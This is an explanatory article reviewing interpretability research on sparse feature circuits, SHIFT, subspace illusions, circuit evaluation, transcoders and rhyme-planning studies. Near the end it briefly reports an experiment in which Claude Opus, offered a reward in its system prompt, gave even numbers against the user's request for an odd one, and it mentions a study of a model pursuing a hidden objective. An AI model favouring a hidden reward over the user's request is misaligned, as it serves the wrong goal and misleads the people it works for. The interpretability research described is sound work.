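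Here m(C) is the average metric with only the circuit intact, m(M) is that metric for the full model, and m(∅) is the metric with every node set to its average value. A circuit scores 1 if it performs as well as the full model and 0 if it performs only as well as the model with every node averaged.

Marks and colleagues report that fewer than 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, while circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. For Gemma 2 2B, a larger model whose SAEs were already public, they report about 500 nodes for most of the performance and about 50,000 neurons for half.

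These comparisons are somewhat biased towards the feature circuits, because an error node is a whole vector, whereas a neuron is a single number. A few error nodes can therefore carry a lot of uninterpreted information, which partly explains why the circuits need so few nodes. Marks and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes did limited damage, but also removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score that any circuit could reach.

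To test completeness, the researchers kept everything except the circuit and calculated the faithfulness of what was left, which should be close to 0 if the circuit contains all the important parts. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every SAE error left in place, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. This is better evidence for the features themselves, because the error nodes couldn't make up for the loss of the features.

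### The circuit that people can read

Marks and colleagues labelled the Pythia-70M circuit for agreement across a relative clause. It has 86 nodes but a faithfulness of only 0.21, which seems to conflict with the finding that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the performance.

Much of the difference comes from the threshold. Each extra node has to be labelled by hand, so they set T_N fairly high, at 0.1, aiming for a small circuit that still scored above 0.2. This keeps the nodes with the largest individual effects and drops many weaker ones that matter in combination. The figure of fewer than 100 nodes is also an average over the four structures, and sentences with a clause between subject and verb may need more nodes than simple ones. The readable explanation of this behaviour therefore covers about a fifth of the model's performance, and the circuits that score better were too large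 to label easily.

Even that score is generous, because the researchers began scoring at layer 2, the third of Pythia's six layers (they are numbered from zero). Early layers mostly process specific words, and the test sentences used different words from the ones that had produced the circuit. A feature for "athlete" would be of no use in a sentence about a secretary. It makes sense not to penalise the circuit for this, but the score doesn't test the first third of the circuit, including much of the stage where the model computes whether the subject is singular.

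The labelled features form two routes from the subject to the verb. On the first, the number detectors promote matching verbs wherever they are in the sentence. The second starts the same way but uses the clause markers to carry the number to the clause's last word. In Gemma, the labelled circuit has 223 nodes and the same faithfulness of 0.21. It contains similar routes, plus features that stay active from the start of a noun phrase to its end and track the main noun's number.

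The circuits also show which behaviours share a mechanism. In Pythia, the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars") shares over 85% of its features with the circuit for relative clauses, and fewer with those for the other two structures. This division matches the two mechanisms that Finlayson and colleagues had observed, which is some evidence that it isn't an artefact of the SAEs.

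### Removing an unwanted cue

If the labels are accurate, researchers should be able to use them to change the model's behaviour predictably. Marks and colleagues tried this with SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method that removes unwanted cues from a classifier.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" tests SHIFT, a method for removing unintended shortcuts from a classifier, on a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses. The training data were short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset, chosen so that every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could get a perfect score by detecting only gender, and no one could tell from the labels whether it was using gender or profession. The usual remedies need some examples that break the pattern, such as male nurses, and SHIFT is meant for cases where there are none.

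The classifier was a linear layer that read Pythia-70M's activations, averaged over all the tokens in a biography. The researchers then took four steps:

1. Find the features that affect the classifier's accuracy on the training data, using the version of the algorithm that sets features to zero. This gave 67 features.
2. Inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the profession. They judged 55 to be irrelevant.
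3. Set those 55 features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear layer on the same biased data.

One discarded feature responded to words about women in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". One retained feature responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

They tested the result on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

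| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier was mostly detecting gender, and got the profession wrong about three times out of four in its worst group. Removing the 55 features fixed most of this. After retraining on data as biased as before, the classifier performed about as well as one trained on balanced data. With most of the gender information gone, the linear layer had to rely on the profession.

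Choosing features by human judgement gave overall accuracy as high as choosing them automatically using the balanced data, and higher accuracy on the worst group. SHIFT also beat an existing method that classifies biographies by their similarity to keywords such as "hospital" and "tenure", which reached 83.3% on profession and 67.7% on the worst group. The researchers had planned to try SHIFT with neurons too, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. In the table, neurons did poorly even when they were chosen using the balanced data.

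The experiment shows that people can understand the features well enough to choose which ones to delete. It's weaker evidence that SHIFT can uncover an unknown problem. The method doesn't require anyone to know the unwanted cue in advance, but the researchers who judged the features had built the dataset around gender, so they knew what to look for.

The task may also have been too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, reports that 10 of the 55 deleted features came from the embeddings. The model hasn't combined any words at that point, so each of those features can depend only on a single token, such as "she". Deleting those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% on the worst group, almost as good as deleting all 55, while deleting the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

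The critique also tested an even simpler method that needs no SAE, which was to remove pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and train a new classifier on an early layer of Pythia-70M. This classifier reached 93.7% accuracy on profession and 89.2% on the worst group, the same as SHIFT with retraining. On the later layer that Marks and colleagues had used, profession accuracy was only 86.5%. The critique faults the dataset rather than SHIFT. A harder test would use a cue that the model has to compute from many words, such as whether an answer is correct or merely flatters the user, because deleting a list of words couldn't remove it.

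### Finding behaviours automatically

In all of these experiments, a person chose the behaviour. The automatic grouping behind the earlier "to" example was part of a larger pipeline. Marks and colleagues based that pipeline on a clustering method that Michaud and colleagues published in 2023.

The pipeline starts with passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and keeps the places where Pythia-70M confidently predicts the correct next token. The loss had to be at most 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the experiment (a probability of at least 90% or 74%). The pipeline leaves out cases where the same pair of tokens appeared earlier in the passage, because the model can get these right by copying, and they would otherwise crowd out more interesting behaviours.

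Next, the pipeline represents each passage by a vector that describes the model's internal state. The researchers tried several kinds of vector, including ordinary activations, feature strengths and estimated effects on the prediction. The pipeline groups passages with similar vectors into clusters. It then finds a circuit for each cluster by estimating how setting each feature to zero would change the negative log probability of the correct token.

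This produced thousands of circuits. In one cluster, the model continues numbered lists, for example by predicting 4 after "Chapter 1 ... Chapter 2 ... Chapter 3 ... Chapter". The circuit combines two kinds of feature. Some detect that a particular number followed the current word earlier in the text, with separate features for separate numbers. Others are more general and promote the next item after many different numbers and letters. Earlier researchers had found both processes in attention heads, using examples they had designed for the purpose. The pipeline found them again without anyone specifying them in advance.

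A few good examples don't show how well the pipeline works overall. Marks and colleagues annotated some of the circuits and published the rest without labels. They call evaluating the clusters and circuits an open problem, and acknowledge that much of their evaluation is qualitative. For subject-verb agreement, they could compare each circuit with earlier research and with a task that had a right answer. Clusters of passages have no such standard, and people can often invent a plausible story about a graph of features. Although the pipeline makes circuits easy to produce, checking whether each one is correct takes as much work as before.

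## Where do feature circuits fall short?

A feature circuit can only include features from its dictionaries, so it inherits the SAEs' omissions and distortions.

### What the dictionaries miss

Marks and colleagues estimate that SAE errors account for only 1–15% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations. But a part of the activation with little variance can still strongly affect the output, as the damage from removing the residual stream's error nodes showed. Keeping those nodes in the graph leaves the explanation incomplete wherever one of them carries much of the effect.

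A concept can also lack a feature of its own. In splitting, a dictionary spreads one concept over several features. If five features share an effect that one would otherwise have had, all five may fall below the circuit's threshold for inclusion. In absorption, a specialised feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature for plural nouns might stay at zero on "managers" because a feature for "managers" already covers the plural. A researcher who saw the zero might wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the plural. Some concepts may not fit a single direction, and a standard SAE has no other way to represent them.

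The method also needs many sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The recipe that Marks and colleagues used for Pythia-70M would require 97 for a 32-layer model such as Llama 3.1 8B. They call training the SAEs the main bottleneck to scaling, and they were counting on other groups to publish SAEs for large open models. Other groups have done so for some models, but a researcher who wants to study a new or newly fine-tuned model may still have to train them.

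### Recovered, interpretable, useful

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates several claims that need different evidence but that people often treat as one when they say "the SAE works". An SAE might recover the features that a model really has, its features might have accurate descriptions, and they might be useful for some task. Success at one doesn't imply success at the others.

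The clearest evidence on **recoverability** comes from synthetic data, because a researcher who generates the data knows the true features. In one experiment in the survey, an SAE that kept only the K strongest features for each input recovered 98.4% of 128 true features at K = 20, but 23.4% at K = 50. Another type of SAE recovered 100% when the feature frequencies it assumed covered the full range, and 3.9% when they didn't. Recovery can therefore fall sharply when a setting is wrong, and with a real model nobody has a list of true features to check against. These figures don't show which SAE is best for language models.

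For interpretability, Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's label as a hypothesis about when the feature will be active. A label based only on a few strongly activating passages is weakly supported. Support is stronger if the label predicts the feature's activity on new text, including hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the positive examples but lack the property. For a "plural subject" feature, a good hard negative would be a singular subject next to a plural noun. The label should also distinguish the feature from similar ones, since "text about politics" might fit hundreds of features equally well.

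Feature labels and dictionary-wide interpretability scores can both mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the passages that most activate a neuron can suggest different meanings in different datasets. They studied neurons, but people usually label SAE features from the same kind of evidence. Heap and colleagues compared SAEs on trained models with SAEs on randomised ones and found similar aggregate interpretability scores in several settings. A high average score therefore doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

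How useful SAE features seem depends heavily on what they are compared with. In one benchmark for steering Llama 3.1 8B towards answering in a chosen language, steering with a difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the SAE version of the same method scored 42.3. The two used different layers (20 and 25), so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. In classification, SAE features beat a baseline that read only the last token's activation, but much of the apparent advantage disappeared when another study gave the baseline information from all the tokens. SHIFT's success with the biased classifier favours SAEs, but deleting pronouns and titles worked about as well on that task.

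Even a useful feature may play no part in the model's normal computation. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can predict sentiment, or change it when a researcher edits the feature, even if the model doesn't normally use that feature to determine sentiment.

### The subspace illusion

Editing a feature changes an activation along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such an edit can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

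Suppose v is a direction of length 1, and p is how far an activation extends along it. Patching along v moves only that part of the activation to its value in the source run:

patched activation = activation + (p_source − p) v

Patching along a direction v can change the output only if the activation's projection onto v differs between the two runs and moving along v affects later computation. An interpretability illusion arises when v gets these two properties from unrelated parts of the activation. The **disconnected** part differs between the runs but doesn't affect later computation. The **dormant** part could affect the output but has the same value in both runs.

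Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units. It copies its input x to h₁ and h₃, leaves h₂ at zero, and computes 2h₂ + h₃ as its output. The output therefore always equals x. To patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

1. Record the hidden units, which are (1, 0, 1) for the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the input 5.
2. Choose v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), an equal mixture of h₁, which is disconnected, and h₂, which is dormant.
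3. Compute p, which is 1/√2 in the first run and 5/√2 in the second. The difference comes entirely from h₁.
4. Add the difference along v, which is (2, 2, 0). The hidden units become (3, 2, 1).
5. Compute the output: 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network behaves exactly as if its input had been 5, but h₃, the only unit that normally carries the input to the output, is still 1. The change went through h₂, which is zero on every real input.

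Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. Later layers need information about which of the two names came first. To find a direction that carries this information, the researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. They applied it to the MLP at layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and to the residual stream just after it.

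| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% would wipe out the model's average preference for the right name. It's suspicious that one direction in the MLP has a large effect when replacing the whole layer has almost none. Most of that effect also disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed, which shouldn't happen if the direction carried a signal that the model used. The residual stream direction passes the same check. Such illusions can easily arise in an MLP because many of its dimensions are disconnected from the output. In GPT-2 small, the middle vector has 3,072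 entries and the output has 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the middle vector are disconnected.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They make three main objections.

Wu and colleagues argue that genuine directions also fail the check. In the toy network, removing the disconnected part of h₃'s own direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the unit that really carries the input would count as illusory. But this happens only if the vector is left at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but here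 it removes it. The rescaled check isn't much use in the toy network either, because with only one output, both directions reduce to the same line and the illusory one passes too.

Wu and colleagues also regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since DAS often reaches far higher figures, such as about 85% in their own study of a reasoning task. They add that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can mean very little. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three components with effects of this size could change the answer together. This defence is reasonable here because the model starts with a strong preference for the right name, roughly 33 to 1.

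Wu and colleagues' third objection is to a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only have learned to return the other fact's answer, and that it should have to work on facts outside its training data. This seems right, and the same test is a good one for any direction trained to have an effect.

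The two groups agree on more than the exchange suggests. Wu and colleagues also found the name order in the residual stream after layer 8, where their DAS interventions changed 70% of answers, and hardly at all in the MLP, where they changed 4%. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a pathway that becomes active only under intervention reveals hidden structure in the model or misleads the researcher. Such a pathway is misleading for someone who wants to know how the model produced its original answer.

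Feature circuits are probably less exposed to this problem than DAS, because an SAE learns to reconstruct activations, whereas DAS searches for directions that change the answer. Marks and colleagues also placed their SAEs on the MLP's output instead of its wide hidden layer, which avoids the largest disconnected space. But they estimate a feature's effect by multiplying a gradient by a change, and the two could come from different parts of the feature's direction. If that direction had a dormant part, other features or the SAE error would have to cancel it in normal runs, and swapping only the one feature would disrupt that cancellation. This is a reason to test features in combination and with values that occur naturally.

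### Is a faithful circuit the mechanism?

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour without being the only circuit that does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) tested how much a circuit depends on the words in the prompts. The task was to copy a token from an earlier sequence, as in A B C D ... A B C, where D comes next. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by how common each token was in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They found circuits in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh samples per condition for each model, which gave 75 circuits in all.

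ACDC starts from the whole model and tests one connection between components at a time. It replaces the signal on that connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different connections. This looks like evidence that the model copies rare tokens differently.

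But circuits from one band generally worked on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also worked. Even repeated runs within one band gave different circuits that did the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm picks one of many equivalent circuits, depending on small differences between samples. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests distinguished the two. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave the same pattern as the copying task.

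Evaluation can make a circuit look more accurate than it is. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one outgoing connection in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the connections that ACDC had selected. They found that the looser test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so in the worst cases most of a circuit's apparent success came from connections outside it.

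*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* explains why a good circuit may not be unique. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues ask whether the score favours the better of two circuits. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits and scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on separate prompts (or, in a task about completing years, an acceptable answer). A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the higher score does worse on the separate prompts.

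Misranking occurred even when the researchers used no discovery algorithm and only swapped parts in and out of known circuits. It also occurred among the circuits that four algorithms found for four tasks in pretrained language models. The table gives the percentage of pairs misranked for each way of replacing the signals outside the circuit.

| Algorithm | Signals from another prompt | Average signals | Zeros |
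|---|---|---|---|
| EAP (attribution patching) | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG (integrated gradients) | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP (learns which connections to keep) | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

In the first column, the wrongly preferred circuit was worse by only about one or two percentage points on average, so many of these mistakes would matter little. Some mismatch is inevitable, because a circuit can match the probabilities well overall and still tip a few close answers the wrong way. But with zeros, the losses were sometimes much larger, averaging 11.75 points for Edge-SP.

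Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replacement signals. The parts kept in a circuit normally receive input from the rest of the model, and the replacements make them compute under unfamiliar conditions. To test this, the researchers restored the original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 cases, the better circuit then scored higher, both on the prompts used to choose the connections and on new ones. Allowing up to 50 attempts per pair made success easier, but 60 cases needed only about 5% of the eligible groups of connections. The separate test of behaviour also replaces signals outside the circuit, so it doesn't show the original mechanism directly either.

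Neither study tested SAE features. Their percentages apply to circuits of attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them, and Bayat Makou and colleagues explicitly leave open whether feature circuits are equally non-unique. Features might reduce the non-uniqueness because they separate signals that a whole component mixes together, but they might also increase it because there are far more combinations to choose from.

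The problems with evaluation also affect feature circuits. Marks and colleagues compute faithfulness by setting every node outside the circuit to its average, which is one of the replacements that caused misranking. They also leave the paths between the remaining nodes intact. A high score therefore supports the choice of features but doesn't test the edges between them, which are supposed to explain how the behaviour arises.

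The low overlap between some of the agreement circuits in Pythia-70M doesn't by itself establish that the model uses separate mechanisms. The match with Finlayson and colleagues' results supports that interpretation, but running each circuit on the other's sentences would test it more directly.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

**Transcoders** are one attempt to make the original method more accurate and less resource-intensive. A transcoder is a dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input, rather than reconstructing the activation it reads, so its features stand in for the MLP's computation. A per-layer transcoder does this for one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder also helps predict the outputs of later MLPs, which gives sparser circuits but makes it harder to train.

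Ameisen and colleagues introduced a method for building circuits from transcoders in 2025. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe an open-source version that handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. It works on one prompt at a time:

1. Run the model and record its attention patterns and the scaling factors in its normalisation steps.
2. Substitute the transcoders for the MLPs, and add an error node wherever a transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's. This is the **replacement model**.
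3. Hold the recorded attention patterns and scaling factors fixed.
4. Compute the direct effect of each earlier node on each later feature and on the most likely next tokens.
5. Remove weak nodes and edges, then label and group the features that remain.

With everything in step 3 fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are inside the features themselves. The input to any feature is then a plain sum:

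input to feature t = Σ (direct effect of earlier node s on t) + constant

The earlier nodes are token embeddings, features and errors. Because the sum is linear, one backward pass from t gives all of its incoming effects exactly, without integrated gradients. Building the attribution graph also requires no second prompt, dataset or purpose-built metric, and no dictionaries for the attention outputs or residual stream.

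"Exactly" applies only to the replacement model with its attention frozen. In the athlete sentence, a graph could show a feature for "singular" at "athlete" influencing a feature at the final "like", but not why the attention head attended to "athlete" instead of "managers", because the method takes the attention pattern as given. This is much of what a researcher studying agreement across a clause would want to know. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that transcoder circuits often miss features that matter for attention, and mention later work that adds SAEs for attention or the residual stream, which would bring back some of the dictionaries that the method had removed.

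The graph still contains error nodes, and it may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence passes through them. A graph for one prompt may not apply to another. To check the explanation, the researcher still has to intervene on the features in the original model, and the library includes tools for this.

### Back to neurons

Part of the original case for SAEs was that circuits of neurons were far too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier studies used the wrong neurons. Marks and colleagues counted the entries of any activation vector as neurons, including those of the MLP's output, but nothing in the model's structure makes those entries likely to be meaningful individually. In the MLP's wide middle vector, the model applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, which makes those entries more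 likely to have individual roles.

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement tests in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching from the MLP's output to its middle vector made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. They closed the remaining gap by estimating effects with a different method, RelP, which treats attention patterns, normalisation factors and part of each activation function as constants when it computes the gradient. RelP takes one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten in their set-up. With about 200 neurons, faithfulness and completeness were both close to perfect.

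Building circuits from neurons removes the need to train SAEs. It also removes the error nodes, because neurons are part of the model and leave no reconstruction error. This makes it practical to study many checkpoints from a training run, each of which might otherwise need new SAEs. The result weakens Marks and colleagues' comparison of circuit sizes.

A short list of neurons still isn't an explanation, because somebody has to work out what each one does, and many may be polysemantic. The study in which people rated features as easier to interpret than neurons doesn't settle this, because it used the broader definition of a neuron. Like attribution graphs, RelP also leaves out effects that pass through changes in attention. Arora and colleagues evaluate the final circuits on the unmodified model, so a serious omission should lower the score. But a circuit of MLP neurons doesn't identify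 the attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb.

### Training a model to have simple circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) go further and change the model itself. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

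For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers found the smallest set of nodes that could do the task to a given standard with all other nodes set to their average values. The circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model that was about equally good at predicting code. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, which suggests they are necessary as well as sufficient.

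One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP produces one signal for "this is a quotation mark" and another for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. The circuit has no error nodes, and every edge is an actual weight in the model.

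Another circuit closes nested lists. It measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and it did, both in the full sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for a mechanism than a high faithfulness score on familiar ones.

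Weight-sparse training needs no SAEs and no gradient estimates of feature effects, but it requires training a new model. Weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. The team also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day to interpret, even though the circuits were small.

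To explain an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention module and MLP. The results are preliminary. They also note that each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations, so a researcher who uses one again has to ask how much the translation leaves out.

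## What happened when both approaches were used on the same behaviour?

No published study appears to have tested Patchscopes and sparse feature circuits on the same behaviour in the same model. The closest evidence comes from four behaviours that researchers have studied with both a tool that turns activations into text and a tool that finds features. Apart from Patchscopes itself, these tools are related methods developed later, so the results may not apply to the original methods.

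| Behaviour | Tool that produces text | Tool that finds features | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step factual recall | Patchscopes | Attribution graph | No |
| Planning a rhyme | NLA | Attribution graph | Partly |
| Ignoring a tool's result | NLA | Attribution graph | Yes |
| Pursuing a hidden objective | NLA | SAE, without a circuit | Yes |

### Two-step factual recall

A model could complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" by first identifying the performer as John Lennon, then retrieving the name of his wife, Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which does not appear in the prompt. The original Patchscopes experiment on such questions had 46 examples. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) wrote 82,020 such questions from Wikidata and used a few hundred for each of six Llama and Pythia models.

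They first removed questions a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they dropped a question if the model still produced "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

A Patchscope on the activation at "Imagine" produced the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the Patchscope first produced the bridge entity at layer 7.7 on average for correctly answered questions. The final answer became readable at the last token around layer 17. As in the original attribute tests, a case counted as a success if the Patchscope worked at any target layer. Here, only one of three texts had to be correct.

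This order suggests that the model identifies Lennon early, moves that information to the last token, and looks up his wife there. To check the middle step, Biran and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to "Imagine", seven layers at a time, and looked for changes in the output. They also tried to decode the bridge entity at the last token. At least one of these tests detected the transfer in 71% to 97% of cases.

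They suspected that wrong answers occur when the model identifies the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers lack the second fact. To test this, they used **back-patching**, which copies an activation from a later layer to the same position in an earlier layer, on the same prompt, so that more layers can process it. For 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, back-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

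A 40-layer model has up to 780 such pairs, so some successes may be luck, as in the original experiment. The timing evidence is also mixed, because the bridge entity became readable later for wrong answers than for right ones in four of the six models but earlier in the other two. In Llama 3 8B, it was readable in 46% of cases for both right and wrong answers.

*CaKE* (2025) tests more directly whether models use the bridge entity, which is France in the prompt "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is". If a model uses it, replacing the representation of France with one of China should change the answer to "Renminbi". Replacements like this had the expected effect in over 80% of cases in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

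In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Claude Haiku 3.5. They built an attribution graph from a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features and grouped related features by hand. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin".

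The researchers then changed those features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model produce words that weren't capitals. The researchers also used a prompt about Oakland to find "California" features. When they activated these in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the "Texas" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

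Both studies give evidence of an intermediate step, but the graph shows what the model combines with it. It also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route. A Patchscope that produced "Texas" would not have revealed this shortcut. Biran and colleagues' filter might have excluded the prompt if Haiku completes "The capital of Dallas is" with "Austin".

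The graph takes the attention patterns as given, whereas Biran and colleagues intervened on attention directly. They also covered far more questions. The Dallas graph is one example selected from the cases that worked, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The intermediate step seems to be common, at least for state capitals. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that found a group of features for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. Doubling the strength of these features made the right answer more likely, and setting them to zero made it less likely. The 97% isn't comparable with the Patchscopes figures, because the questions, models and scoring were all different, so it doesn't show that graphs are more sensitive.

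### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

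To test whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed them and activated a "green" feature from another poem. The last word changed only when they did this at the newline. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so that the line could end naturally in "habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, activating a feature for a new word made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time.

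Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems investigated. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have lacked features for some of the words, and the graph doesn't show which.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the same couplet with an NLA on Claude Opus 4.6. At the newline, the explanation repeatedly gave "rabbit" as the likely ending and included invented details about other lines of verse. To steer Opus at that token, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation.

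With a strong enough edit, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Only about half of the attempts worked, and some lines were incoherent, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is causal evidence that the explanation contained something relevant to the rhyme. But the researchers chose a prompt and a token where the earlier graph had already revealed a plan, so the result isn't an independent discovery of planning. The edit might also have made the word "mouse" more likely in general without replacing a plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and point to another experiment that avoids it.

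In that experiment, the system prompt offered Opus a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanation to describe a penalty instead of a reward, and the resulting change to the activation made odd answers more common than a random change did. The edit didn't specify which number to produce, so it seems to have affected how the model represented the reward. The behaviour was fragile, though, and didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public API.

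In the rhyme experiment, the researchers also tried replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited explanation. This failed in Opus. In Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read from the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. This is the closest the rhyme evidence comes to a comparison within one model. The two approaches agreed in Haiku 3.5, but the feature analysis had helped the NLA by identifying which layer to read.

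### The same rhyme test in open models

Other models may produce rhymes differently. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activation at the newline. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the newline than at the first word of the second line.

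Then they used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. They replaced the newline activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme and checked whether the second line switched to that rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, it did in up to 63% of samples, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the newline had almost no effect at any layer, while patching the last word of the first line worked well.

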